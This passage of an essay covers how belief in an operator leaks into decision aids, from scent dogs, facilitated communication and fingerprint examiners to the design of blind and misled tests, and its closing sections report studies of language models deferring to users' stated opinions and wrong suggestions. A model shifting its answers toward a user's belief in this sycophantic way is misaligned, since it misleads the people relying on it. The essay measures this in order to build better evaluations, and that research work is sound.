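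Dogs are the obvious example of an aid with real ability and an operator who can influence it. Beran describes an experiment on misled handlers, which was reported in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011). The researchers had 18 certified police teams each make eight searches in a church. According to their university, UC Davis (2011), they told handlers that each room might contain up to three target scents, and that red paper would mark the spot in two of the four rooms. Some rooms also held sausage and tennis balls as decoys. No room contained drugs or explosives, so every alert was false.

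Handlers reported 225 alerts in the 144 searches. They reported at least one alert in 85% of searches, and only one team appears to have had none in any search. The total number of alerts did not differ between rooms with red paper and rooms without it, but their locations did. In rooms with the paper, which only the humans could interpret as a mark, alerts clustered there, and handlers reported more of them at the paper than at the sausage and tennis balls.

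The study does not show that belief caused all 225 alerts, because every handler expected targets in every room and there was no group without that expectation for comparison. The main evidence that belief had an effect is where the alerts fell. Ensminger and Papet (2011) also argue in *Cueing and Probable Cause* that odour may have lingered in every room, because an experimenter, to keep up the deception, had carried bags of marijuana and gunpowder into each one and briefly set them down by the door. Lit and her colleagues noted that no dog alerted at that spot. Stray odour would also have no obvious reason to collect around pieces of red paper.

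Ensminger and Papet also regret the lack of video, without which nobody can tell whether the dogs responded to their handlers or the handlers called alerts that the dogs never gave. That distinction matters less for judging the team as a decision aid than for training, because the handler's call is what leads to a search. A stronger objection is that police are seldom told exactly where drugs are. Ensminger and Papet compare the experiment to searching a car after officers have watched someone load it with marijuana. They think courts should probably use the study to weigh an alert, not to exclude it.

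The follow-up evidence is mixed. DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, had 20 professional and 39 sport teams search three areas, the last of them empty. They told half the handlers that there were exactly two targets and told the other half nothing. The uninformed sport teams searched the empty area for 69 seconds longer, but false alerts were no more common among the uninformed handlers of either kind. This is weak evidence against Lit and her colleagues, because the instructions apparently didn't change what handlers believed. Both groups reported the same expectation of finding something in the last area, and nobody had told them anything false. Two of the eight sport handlers who had found both targets, and so should have known that the last area was empty, still called an alert there. K9 Nose Work Blog's *Is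 Your K9 Nose Work Dog Working You* (2014) mentions a 2012 test in which dogs found target scents whatever their handlers believed and the rise in false alerts was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence because the summary is second-hand and gives no figures.

Unlike wands, dogs can clearly detect a hidden target. DeChant and colleagues tested professional teams that didn't know where the target was, and the teams found it in 50% of first areas and 65% of second ones. How much a dog adds on patrol depends on how the police use it. A police dog handler in Washington state told NPR that dogs mainly "confirm what we already suspect", and that they alert about 99% of the time. A dog that alerts in 99% of cases can hardly add any information, however good its sense of smell. If 60% of the cars the handler brings it to contain drugs, an alert can raise the probability that a car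 contains drugs to 60.6% at most.

One association in the Pacific Northwest now certifies its teams with double-blind tests. The trainer who designed the system rolls dice to choose the hiding places, so sometimes there is nothing to find in several searches in a row. He recalled new teams failing such a run at another event because they could not believe nothing was there.

### Facilitated communication

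The same problem has arisen in facilitated communication, in which a helper supports the hand or arm of a disabled person who does not speak while that person points to letters. *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* reports that a court allowed a girl with severe intellectual disability to leave her institution after she typed the request this way, and that several American cases involved sexual abuse allegations typed with a helper.

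Experimenters use a message-passing test to find out whether the person or the helper is choosing the typed words. They show the person one picture and the helper another, and neither can see the other's. If the person saw a key and the helper saw a cup, the experimenter can tell from the typed word who chose it. This is a very pure example of a misled arm, because the helper has a false belief about what the person saw. In controlled tests since the early 1990s, the typed word has typically matched the helper's picture, to the dismay of helpers who sincerely believed they were only steadying a hand.

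Defenders object that people get anxious when tested or struggle to find the word. The open arm, in which both people see the same picture, addresses this fairly well. The person faces the same tester and the same task, so anxiety should spoil those answers too. If those answers are right, but the answers match the helper's picture when the two see different ones, anxiety is a poor explanation.

*Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* finds traces of both people's style in texts written with a helper, which is evidence that the helper is not always the sole author. It can't show who supplied the content of a given message, as the paper acknowledges, and courts need to know that. *Perspective*, which defends the method, stresses that its original aim was to withdraw physical support until the person communicates independently. Someone who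 types alone, with no helper in view, would settle who writes their own messages. But physical support can also be withdrawn while the helper stays present, and a person's presence was enough to cue the horse Clever Hans.

### Adapting the test to an AI aid

An evaluator can test a tax chatbot or a tumour model with the same three arms. The test starts with cases whose answers are settled by something other than the opinion of people like the users, such as surgical pathology for a tumour or a final ruling for a tax question. If the answer key comes from the users' own colleagues, an aid that repeats the profession's beliefs will score well. The set also needs cases where the right answer is that nothing is wrong. Settled cases tend to be clearer than average, since a doubtful tumour that nobody removed has no pathology report, so scores on them may overstate the aid's accuracy.

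Then she removes traces of the answer. A referral letter may mention the treatment that followed, or a file name may contain the diagnosis. She can check for such clues by removing the real evidence and asking a person or another model to guess the answers from what is left. If the guesses beat chance, clues remain. The user may also know something about the answer beforehand. In *Feasibility study on using a detection dog to localize hibernacula*, a dog found a tagged adder's winter refuge in a search that was formally double-blind, but the researchers discounted the find because the handler had steered the dog towards it, probably from knowledge of earlier surveys.

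A language model's training data may include the case and its outcome. The safest cases are unpublished or have outcomes that became known only after the training data ends. With older cases, the evaluator can change a detail that alters the right answer and check whether the output changes too. A much higher score on old cases than on equally difficult new ones also suggests that the model memorized outcomes. The evaluator should also turn off web search, or the aid may look up the ruling.

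Before the first trial, she writes down the number of cases, the pass mark, the exact version and settings of the model, and the grounds for discarding a run. The vendor and the users then sign a statement that the conditions are fair, as the Mexican officers did. The vendor should not see the cases or the answer key.

She assigns cases to the arms at random and mixes the arms through the day. In the open arm the user reads a short briefing that gives the right answer, in the misled arm an equally plausible one that gives a wrong answer, and in the blind arm no briefing. Different users see the same case in different arms, and no user sees a case twice. They put their questions to the aid in their own words, because a belief can leak through the wording. (Changing only the stated belief in an otherwise fixed question is a separate experiment.)

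Each user writes down her own probability after the briefing and before seeing the output. This shows whether the briefing changed her mind, a point on which the experiment by DeChant and colleagues had trouble. It also provides the baseline for the blind arm. The wand operators did not know which box was right, so a device that echoed them scored at chance. A doctor who has read the file already has a view, and an aid that echoes it will match her accuracy, so the aid has to be more accurate than she is.

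Misleading people can make them resent the research. Trainers and handlers denounced the church experiment, and Lit told NPR that she could not get their cooperation for further research. A colleague recalled that people felt "duped". An evaluator can avoid much of this by using only closed cases, where no patient or taxpayer can come to harm, and by telling users at the start that some briefings will be false. The warning will make users more suspicious, so results from the misled group will probably understate the effect of a sincere belief.

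### How many cases

Suppose users are right 80% of the time and the vendor expects the aid to be right 84% of the time. In a test of 20 cases, the aid's expected lead is less than one case, so a test that was large enough for the GT200 would be useless here.

Only cases where one is right and the other wrong affect the lead. If their errors are independent, the aid alone is right in 0.20 × 0.84, or 16.8%, of cases, and the user alone in 0.80 × 0.16, or 12.8%. They therefore differ in 29.6% of cases. Over n cases, the aid's expected lead is 0.04n, and chance makes the lead vary with a standard deviation of about √(0.296n). A common standard is to accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference where there is none and to want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. That requires an expected lead of about 2.8 standard deviations, so

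n = (2.8/0.04)² × 0.296 ≈ 1,450.

The aid's expected lead is then 58 cases, and it needs a lead of 41 to pass. If the aid and the user make many of the same mistakes and differ in only 12% of cases, about 590 cases are enough, because there is less noise. If instead the expected advantage is two points rather than four, the evaluator needs about 6,000. When each user judges many cases, her habits make the results less independent, so the evaluator needs even more.

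Detecting an echo takes far fewer cases. The aid that followed its operator one time in five scored 90% in the open arm and 70% in the misled arm, so about 62 cases in each arm give the same 80% chance of detecting the difference. A hospital with only a few hundred settled cases can therefore find out whether an aid follows its users long before it can find out whether the aid is slightly better than they are.

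## Showing experts the same evidence with different background information

An evaluator can test whether an expert follows other people's beliefs even without cases whose correct answers are known. She gives the expert evidence he has already judged, with different background information, and sees whether his conclusion changes. If an examiner calls two fingerprints a match one year and a mismatch another year, at least one conclusion is wrong, and the change can't have come from the prints, which were the same both times.

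Contextual bias is psychologists' term for a change in how an expert reads evidence, caused by information irrelevant to that reading. A forensic laboratory is also a decision aid. Detectives send it a print from a crime scene, a print from their suspect and often some account of the case, and it sends back a conclusion. If the account influences the conclusion, it partly reflects what the detectives already believed.

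### Five examiners and the Madrid print

The best-known experiment of this kind used a story based on a real mistake. After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, investigators found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators. The FBI searched its database for similar prints, and its examiners concluded that the fingerprint belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a Muslim lawyer in Oregon. Several other experts checked the identification and agreed. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, Mayfield spent 14 days in custody before the FBI examined the prints of another man, Daoud, withdrew the identification and apologised. The Los Angeles Times' *Report Says Mistaken Arrest Was Due to FBI's Sloppy Work* (2006) quotes the inspector general's finding that the FBI's experts had overlooked "important differences" between the prints.

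Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist, wanted to know whether examiners would reverse their own past matches if they were told the prints came from this case. David Charlton, who ran a British police fingerprint laboratory and later became a co-author of the study, was certain they would not and urged Dror not to waste his time, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*.

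Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five fingerprint examiners who had 17 years' experience on average and did not know what the Mayfield print looked like. The examiners had agreed in writing to be tested without their knowledge at some point in the next 12 months. For each of them, the researchers took from the archives a pair of prints that the same examiner had declared a match in a real criminal case in 2000. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched. A colleague then gave each examiner their own old pair and said it was the Mayfield pair, which the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The examiners were told to ignore this background and judge only the prints, and they could take as long as they liked and use their normal equipment.

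One examiner again called the pair a match. Three now said the prints definitely came from different people, and the fifth said there was too little information to decide.

The examiners' change of mind was reasonable in one respect. Anyone who hears from a trusted colleague that a pair of prints is a famous false match has excellent reason to believe that the prints don't match. But the examiners were wrong to report this belief as if it came from examining the ridges. Anyone who received that report would have counted the colleague's statement twice.

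Five people are too few to tell how common the effect is. Four of the five changed their minds, so the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 28% to over 99%. The experiment also had no comparison group, so it couldn't show how many would have changed their minds if nobody had mentioned Madrid.

### How often examiners contradict themselves anyway

Dror and Charlton (2006), in *Why Experts Make Errors*, added that comparison. They gave each of six other examiners eight pairs of prints that the examiner had judged before, four as matches and four as exclusions (prints from different people). Half of the pairs in each group were relatively hard. Four of the eight pairs came with no background information. The other four came with everyday case information suggesting that the earlier conclusion was wrong, for example that the suspect had confessed or had been in police custody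 at the time of the crime.

Charlton's doctoral thesis, *An Industrial Revolution for Fingerprint Science* (2011), gives the result for every pair, so readers can count the changes by type.

| Earlier conclusion | Difficulty | Changed, no story | Changed, story suggesting the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Hard | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Match | Easier | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Exclusion | Hard | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
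| Exclusion | Easier | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| All | | 2 of 24 | 4 of 24 |

The examiners reversed or abandoned 17% of their earlier conclusions when they were given a misleading story and 8% when they weren't. This is weak evidence that the stories had an effect. If they had none and the six changes fell at random among the 48 trials, at least four would land in the half with stories about one time in three. One examiner also made three of the six changes.

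The direction of the changes is also puzzling. All four changes under a misleading story were from a match to something else. A story suggesting guilt, such as a confession, produced no changes in 12 attempts, and the only exclusion that became a match did so without a story. Charlton suggests that examiners need less evidence to exclude a suspect than to identify one, so matches are easier to overturn. Even if that is right, the experiment doesn't support the worry that matters most to an innocent suspect, that a confession could lead an examiner to declare a false match.

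The Scotsman's *Fresh doubts over fingerprint evidence* (2006) reported that the biasing stories had led four of the six experts to change their minds. But one of those four changed only a conclusion about a control pair, which came with no story, so the stories can account for changes by at most three experts.

The repeats without a story may be the more important result. Certified examiners in good standing contradicted themselves in one of every 12 of these repeats, when nobody was trying to influence them. Dror and Rosenthal (2008), in *Meta-Analytically Quantifying the Reliability and Biasability of Forensic Experts*, put the consistency of such experts at 89%, far below what the profession expected. These repeats didn't exactly reproduce the original conditions either, because the examiners had presumably known something about each case the first time.

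This baseline also helps in judging the Madrid experiment. If examiners change 11% of their conclusions anyway, at least four of five would change theirs in about one in 1,500 experiments. If they changed a sixth, as they did for the hard matches shown again without a story, this would happen in about one in 300. The baseline would have to be above a third for ordinary inconsistency to be a plausible explanation. So the Madrid story very probably influenced those examiners, although it was an unusually strong one.

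But the baseline undermines another argument in the first paper. Dror and colleagues wrote that if they had tested ten times as many experts and none of the additional ones had changed their minds, about 10% would still have proved susceptible to context. That would be four changes in 50, or 8%, which is the same rate at which experts changed their minds when given no story.

### Why the effect comes and goes

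A common objection is that the researchers used hard prints. Charlton's thesis describes the Madrid experiment's pairs as difficult, and five of the six changes in the follow-up were on hard pairs. The figures are therefore not error rates for ordinary casework, where many comparisons are easy. The effect still matters, because people most need expert help with the hard cases.

We should also expect this pattern if examiners add up evidence and announce a match once it passes a threshold. Dror and Wertheim (2011) use this model in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* to explain why bias doesn't always change a decision. Suppose an examiner declares a match when her log-odds are above 4.6 (odds of about 100 to 1), and a misleading story lowers them by 1. A pair she would have put at 5 falls to 4, so she no longer calls it a match. A clear pair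 at 9 falls to 8 and remains a match. The story influenced her equally in both cases, but counting changed conclusions would reveal only the first. An evaluator who asks for a probability as well as a verdict can detect the influence in both.

Larger experiments have found smaller effects or none. In *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) divided 43 experts into three groups that differed in whether they heard another examiner's conclusion. The effect was smaller on experts than on novices, but they still concluded that "some fingerprint specialists can be biased by contextual information". In *The Effects of Cognitive Bias, Examiner Experience*, Pena gave experts and students varying amounts of case information and detected no benefit from withholding it, but concluded that measuring such effects would take more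 experts and a wider range of material. The effect may also depend on the stage of the work. Charlton describes research by Schiffer and Champod in which case information did not affect how many features people marked on a crime-scene print before they compared it with anyone's finger.

Psychologists writing in The Open University's *CSI* complain that some studies of contextual bias had very small samples, some had no control group, and some didn't measure accuracy. They consider it premature to remove context from forensic work, because context may influence examiners without causing errors. OSAC's *Effects of contextual information during friction ridge examinations* (2025), a research request from an American forensic standards body, still described existing studies as inadequate and ranked the need for research as medium.

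Confessions are usually true, so an examiner who is swayed by them may well be right more often. But she will then add less information than her accuracy suggests. Suppose the ridges favour a match by 10 to 1, a confession independently favours guilt by 5 to 1, and the jury starts from even odds. The correct total is 50 to 1. If the examiner counts the confession and reports 50 to 1, and the jurors, who have also heard about it, count it again, they arrive at 250 to 1.

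Real laboratories do receive this sort of background information. In Scotland, Shirley McKie, a police detective, received £750,000 in damages after fingerprint experts wrongly said she had left a print at a murder scene. The Scotsman reported that experts who looked at the print knew their colleagues had already decided it was hers. It also reported evidence that detectives routinely gave examiners lists of people, usually fellow officers, they wanted to rule out. The interim head of Scotland's police services authority replied that "consistent results from different examiners" proved the conclusions valid. Such agreement proves little when each examiner knows what the last one concluded. Several experts had also agreed on Mayfield's identification.

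### When a computer supplies the background

In the Mayfield case, the suspect's name came to the examiners from a computer, not a detective. An automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) compares a crime-scene print with millions of stored prints and returns a ranked list of the most similar, usually with a score for each. An examiner then decides which of them matches, if any. The examiner should be checking the system, but starts work already knowing which prints it ranked highest.

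Dror and Wertheim tested how this ranking influenced 23 qualified examiners, about half of them certified by the main professional association. The examiners worked remotely through a secure website and believed the test was part of their normal casework. Each received 160 crime-scene prints of medium or low quality, each with a list of 10 or 20 candidates, and had to give a verdict on every candidate. In total, they examined 3,680 lists and made 55,200 comparisons. About half of the lists contained the true match, which the researchers placed first, near the top, near the bottom or last. Different examiners saw the same print with the match in different places.

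| Position of the true match | Share of examiners' verdicts that missed it |
|---|---|
| First | 26.20% |
| Second (of 10) or third (of 20) | 28.30% |
| Eighth (of 10) or fifteenth (of 20) | 31.25% |
| Last | 26.32% |

A miss here means the examiner wrongly excluded the true match or called it inconclusive. The differences between positions are well within what chance would produce (p = 0.336), and examiners did as well when the true match came last as when it came first. But they spent significantly longer on the true match when it was at the top of the list.

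Dror and Wertheim then found that position did matter among quick comparisons, where examiners were more likely to miss a match that was lower on the list. This is suggestive, but position also affects how long an examiner looks, so sorting comparisons by time partly undoes the random assignment that made the experiment fair. The quick comparisons at the top may involve different prints or examiners from the quick ones further down. The abstract of the journal version, *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012), states without qualification that position affected both kinds of miss, which is a stronger claim than the table supports.

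Two further experiments in the full report, which used new prints, don't settle the matter. In one, shuffling the candidates so that rank and score no longer followed resemblance raised the odds of a miss by about half. In the other, shuffling had no overall effect on misses, and the position of the true match affected neither misses nor viewing time. Exaggerating the differences between scores had no overall effect on misses in either experiment.

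False matches are the more dangerous error, and examiners made 49 of them in the main experiment. Dror and Wertheim set aside 37 as possible clerical errors because the examiner had marked more than one match on the same list, probably by clicking the wrong button. With or without those 37, false matches clustered in the first two positions, and some examiners chose a wrong candidate near the top when the right one was further down.

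The ranking may have caused this, but the software had put the candidates that most resembled the crime-scene print at the top, so they were also the easiest to mistake for a match. Dror and Wertheim reply that resemblance alone would have produced false matches only on lists that lacked the true match. That doesn't follow, because an examiner can mistake a lookalike for the match and overlook a smudged true match on the same list, and examiners missed more than a quarter of the true matches. The first shuffling experiment offers better evidence of the ranking's influence, because its 31 false matches also clustered near the top. However, the analysis didn't examine the shuffled lists separately.

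It is reasonable for an examiner to pay more attention to the top candidate, because a real AFIS usually ranks the right person first. The danger is that a court hears that the computer ranked the suspect first and that an expert then confirmed the match, and counts these as two findings. How much the expert added depends on how often she would have rejected the top candidate when that candidate was the wrong person.

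### Faces with labels attached

Police facial recognition software compares a face from a surveillance camera with a large collection of photographs and returns candidates for a person to check. Many systems also show a confidence score or biographical details for each candidate. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, studied the effect of this extra information on 149 American adults recruited online. In each of two searches, participants compared a perpetrator's face with three candidates, rated each candidate's similarity from 1 to 7, and said which of them, if any, had committed the crime. None of the candidates was the perpetrator, so every identification was a mistake.

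In one search, the candidates had confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, one candidate was described as having been convicted of similar crimes, one as having been in prison at the time of this crime, and one as having served in the US Coast Guard. The scores and descriptions were assigned to the faces at random.

| Label | Average similarity rating | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
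| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The shares count only the 110 participants who picked someone in the first search and the 84 who did in the second. Confidence scores changed how similar the faces looked to participants (p < 0.001), accounting for about a tenth of the variation in ratings after allowing for differences between participants (partial eta squared = 0.10). But the scores had no detectable effect on whom participants identified.

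The biographical details showed almost the reverse pattern. Their overall effect on similarity ratings was small and narrowly missed statistical significance (partial eta squared 0.02, p = 0.058), although the direct comparison between the convicted man and the Coast Guard veteran was significant (p = 0.028). But participants identified the convicted man about twice as often as either of the others (p = 0.002, reported effect size 0.38). Of the 148 people who did this search, 43 picked him, compared with the 28 expected from an even split.

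The wording of the final question may explain this contrast. Participants were asked who had committed the crime, and a record of similar crimes is evidence of that, even though it isn't evidence of whose face is in the picture. Some participants may have reasoned from the record to guilt without seeing the face any differently. If so, they weren't reasoning very carefully, because 22 people picked the man who had been in prison when the crime took place. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that inattentive participants noticed "prison" and missed the dates.

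Inattention was a problem, as only 21 of the 149 participants made fewer than two errors on a six-item attention check. The researchers kept everyone rather than change their exclusion rule afterwards. Besides their labels, the two searches differed in the race of the candidates, with only white men's faces in the first and only black men's in the second. Most participants were white, so the contrast between scores and biographies could be partly due to race. And since the true perpetrator was never among the candidates, the experiment can't show whether such labels would make people less accurate overall.

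The participants had no training, and some evidence suggests that professional facial examiners decide more cautiously than novices. A reviewer, in comments the journal published with Stewart and Kukucka's paper, added that people who do a single search can't learn how reliable the scores are, as a professional would. These are good reasons not to apply the percentages to specialists, but many real users aren't specialists. Stewart and Kukucka cite a government audit which found that only 5% of FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training, and an experiment in which misleading information influenced experienced crime-scene investigators as much as students. It remains unknown how large the effect is for police officers working on real cases.

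### Building the test

An evaluator should score the person and the machine as one system, from the original query to the final conclusion, because the machine selects which cases the person sees. Suppose an examiner wrongly matches one in 1,000 randomly chosen pairs from different people, but one in 20 close lookalikes. A test with random pairs would put her false-match rate at 0.1%. If a search of a large database turns up a close lookalike in 30% of the cases where the true culprit isn't on file, the examiner and machine together will match an innocent person in about 1.6% of those cases, 16 times the rate in the test. In a passage of the Mayfield report reproduced by Forensic Resources, the inspector general likewise warned that the size of the FBI's database raised the danger of a "close non-match". Dror and Wertheim used a database of only about 3,000 people, so their count of false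 matches probably understates the risk in a national search.

The test also needs repeats in which nothing changes, mixed in with the others. Without them, an evaluator would blame the background for changes of mind that would have happened anyway. To detect a rise in the change rate from a baseline of 8% to 17% with the usual 80% probability, the test needs about 240 repeats of each kind, ten times as many as Dror and Charlton had. The evaluator can get more information from fewer repeats by asking for probabilities, and by attaching stories that point in both directions to cases of each type. She can then separate bias from ordinary inconsistency by checking whether answers tend to shift in the direction of the story.

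Finally, the test should be hidden in ordinary work, because people who know they are being tested may stop believing the background story. Dror and Charlton's follow-up was only partly hidden, because a laboratory director told the examiners that their answers were for an assessment of problematic prints, though not that they had judged the same prints before. Asking experts whether they are biased is no substitute for a test. *Cognitive Bias and Blindness*, a survey of 403 forensic examiners in 21 countries, found that most thought they were immune to bias or could reduce it through willpower. The examiners in the Madrid experiment had explicit instructions to ignore the story, but four of the five still changed their conclusions.

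An evaluator can run a hidden test without deceiving people who never agreed to one if the experts consent months in advance, as they did in the Madrid experiment. She needs old cases that the experts won't recognise. For a doctor, this might be a scan from several years ago with a new name and referral letter. She also needs someone outside the test who knows which cases are planted and can intercept the results, so that nobody treats a patient or arrests a suspect because of background information she invented.

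## Changing the belief stated to a language-model adviser

This experiment is much easier to run on a language model than on a fingerprint examiner. With any memory feature switched off, a model retains nothing from earlier conversations, so an evaluator can show it the same case file a hundred times and change only the opinion stated alongside it.

### Varying the file and the belief separately

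She starts with two versions of a case file, one pointing to yes and one to no. She also writes two versions of the user's message, one in which the user suspects yes and one in which the user suspects no. She runs all four combinations and asks the model for a probability each time. Statisticians call this a factorial test, which varies two or more factors separately and tries every combination. Suppose the model gives these answers.

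| | User suspects yes | User suspects no |
|---|---|---|
| File points to yes | 92% | 60% |
| File points to no | 70% | 25% |

In log-odds, the top row is 2.44 and 0.41, and the bottom row is 0.85 and −1.10. Changing the file from no to yes raises the answer by 1.60 when the user suspects yes and by 1.50 when she suspects no, an average of 1.55. Changing her suspicion from no to yes raises it by 2.04 with the yes file and by 1.95 with the no file, an average of 1.99. The model uses the file rather than only repeating the user's suspicion, but her suspicion changes its answer more than the file does.

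In log-odds, the suspicion shifted the model's answer by nearly the same amount with both files. In percentage points, the shift was 32 with the file that points to yes and 45 with the other, which could make the model seem more suggestible in the second case.

But the comparison between 1.55 and 1.99 depends on how strong the files are. An evaluator could make the file's effect larger just by adding a signed confession. A better test would use two files that differ only in evidence of known strength, such as the result of a laboratory test that is right 90% of the time. Changing that result should produce a swing of 2 × ln 9, or 4.39, so a model that moved by 1.55 would be moving only about a third as far as the evidence warrants.

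Language models often give different answers to the same question, so she repeats each combination many times. She also adds a version that states no opinion, which shows whether the model's answers shift more toward a stated yes than toward a stated no.

### What the user's view is worth

The main difficulty with this test is that a user's view can be real evidence. A nurse who has watched a patient all night knows things that are not in the file. If she is right 80% of the time, her suspicion is evidence at 4 to 1 odds, or 1.39 in log-odds. Changing her stated view from no to yes should then move the log-odds of a fully informed answer by 2.77.

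Whether the aid should make that move depends on its job. If the hospital wants a combined verdict to act on directly, a swing of up to 2.77 is right, and the model in the example gave the nurse's view too little weight. Its swing of 1.99 would suit someone who is right 73% of the time. But if the nurse will combine the output with her own view, as most decision aids leave their users to do, the right swing is zero, because any other makes her count her view twice. The evaluator has to establish the aid's role before she looks at the scores, because the same swing is slightly too small for the first role and a serious flaw in the second.

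The figure of 2.77 also assumes that, among cases with the same true answer, the user's errors are unrelated to whatever is misleading in the file. If she formed her suspicion by reading the same laboratory report, the model has already taken that evidence into account, and even a combined verdict should move little or not at all. Most real users have read the file and also know something else, so 2.77 is an upper limit for them.

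The evaluator assigned the suspicion at random, so it carries no information in the test, but the model's input doesn't include that fact. The test therefore measures how much weight the model gives the user. The evaluator needs other evidence, such as the user's past record, to judge how much weight she deserves.

### Comparing the user with a stranger

Without such a record, an evaluator can at least check whether the model treats the user's opinion differently from anyone else's. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for the probability of an outcome, using three versions of each question. The first mentioned nobody's opinion, the second said that a person with a common first name believed the outcome would happen, and the third replaced that name with "I". The models had to predict how an unfinished conversation would end, judge whether an action was moral, and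 predict whether people in a given country would accept some behaviour.

Their descriptive measure is the change in log-odds from one condition to another. These are the results when the researchers asked directly for a percentage. (The two steps don't add up exactly to the published totals.)

| Model | Adding a stranger's opinion | Replacing the stranger with the user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
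| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Phi-4 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The user's opinion moved every model significantly further than the stranger's did. But the extra effect was small in the two commercial models, and about four fifths of GPT-4o mini's movement came from the presence of an opinion, regardless of whose it was. Claude Haiku 4.5's total shift would move an answer from 50% to 54%.

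If a user were right 80% of the time, her view would justify a shift of 1.39, which is larger than any of these models made. This doesn't show that their shifts were justified, because nobody told the models how reliable the user was, and it is hard to say what being right 80% of the time would mean for a moral question. The experiment shows that models give the user's view more weight than a stranger's, but not that they give it too much, since a person who asks about a situation may well know more about it than a stranger does. The stranger is also an imperfect control because, as Atwell and colleagues point out, a user who mentions only one outside opinion may be hinting at her own.

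Their normative measure is based on whether the model's answers are consistent with each other. The researchers ask the model for the probability of the outcome before the evidence, and for the probability of the evidence if the outcome does or doesn't happen. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should assign to the outcome after the evidence. If the model gives the outcome a 40% probability beforehand, and gives the evidence a probability of 60% if the outcome happens and 20% if it doesn't, its final answer should be 0.24/(0.24 + 0.12), or 67%. The measure is how much the typical gap between that figure and the model's actual answer grows when the user states her opinion. It can be used even for questions that have no answer key.

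On average, the gap grew by 0.059 for the smallest Llama model but shrank by 0.096 for GPT-4o mini when the researchers used five answers to each question. When they separated the cases, the gap grew where a model had already overreacted to the evidence and usually shrank where it had underreacted. The gap grew in the first group because an answer that is already too high must get worse if it moves higher. The shrinkage is a warning that deference to the user can improve the score of a model that underreacts to the evidence.

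Atwell and colleagues also trained the smallest Llama model on its own most consistent answers. The extra effect of the user's opinion over a stranger's fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the effect of the stranger's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66, so the total effect of the user's opinion fell only from 1.16 to 0.78. With five answers per question, that total rose from 0.51 to 0.77. The gap between user and stranger shrank largely because the model had begun to follow the stranger too. An evaluator who reports only the gap would miss this.

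### Why a low score may mean stubbornness

A model can also get a low sycophancy score by ignoring suggestions from every source. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this on four frontier models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option to multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly. The sentence attributed the wrong answer to the user, an acquaintance, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

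The models sometimes followed each of these sources. They followed credible sources much more often than the user, and the user more often than an acquaintance. When the sentence gave a source's accuracy as 20%, 50% or 90%, the models followed the source more often at higher figures. When a credible source and the user backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's answer more often than the user's.

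This pattern suggests that the models treat the user's opinion as evidence, and often give it too much weight, rather than simply trying to please the user. In an experiment that supports this reading, the user's false belief had about the same effect whether researchers told the models that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. A separate task with points at stake checked that the models could use this information about the audience.

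Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the models would correct their mistakes, by adding questions the models had got wrong and pairing them with correct suggestions. These questions made up half of the items behind the following figures.

| Model | Followed the user's suggestion | Followed a credible source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

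Opus 5 ignored experts, textbooks and tools nearly three times out of four, including when they were right. The user's column alone leaves this out, so it makes Opus 5 look like a far better adviser.

Which model is better depends on how often the source that disagrees with it is right. Suppose that either the model or the source is right in every disagreement, and that the model follows right and wrong suggestions equally often. If a textbook is right in 90% of its disagreements with the model, a model that follows it as often as Sonnet 5 does gives the right answer in 88% of them, and one that follows it as often as Opus 5 does gives the right answer in 32%. If a user is right in 20% of disagreements, the model gives the right answer in 33% of them at Sonnet 5's rate of following users and 67% at Opus 5's.

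An evaluator therefore needs to test the model with both an unsupported opinion that it should resist and a well-supported correction that it should accept. A good adviser is much more likely to accept the correction than the opinion. Attempts to reduce sycophancy need both tests too. When Shapira and colleagues instructed models not to defer to the user, the models also became less willing to follow credible sources, and the two declines were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models).

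A possible reason is that sycophancy and responsiveness to reliable corrections depend on some of the same weights. In two small open models, researchers used only examples of sycophancy to choose 1,000 of the billions of weights, then set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic but also less responsive to reliable corrections, while their general abilities stayed almost intact. Nobody outside the companies can repeat this on the closed frontier models, so it remains a guess that the two behaviours share weights there too.

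### Counting changed answers or measuring the slope

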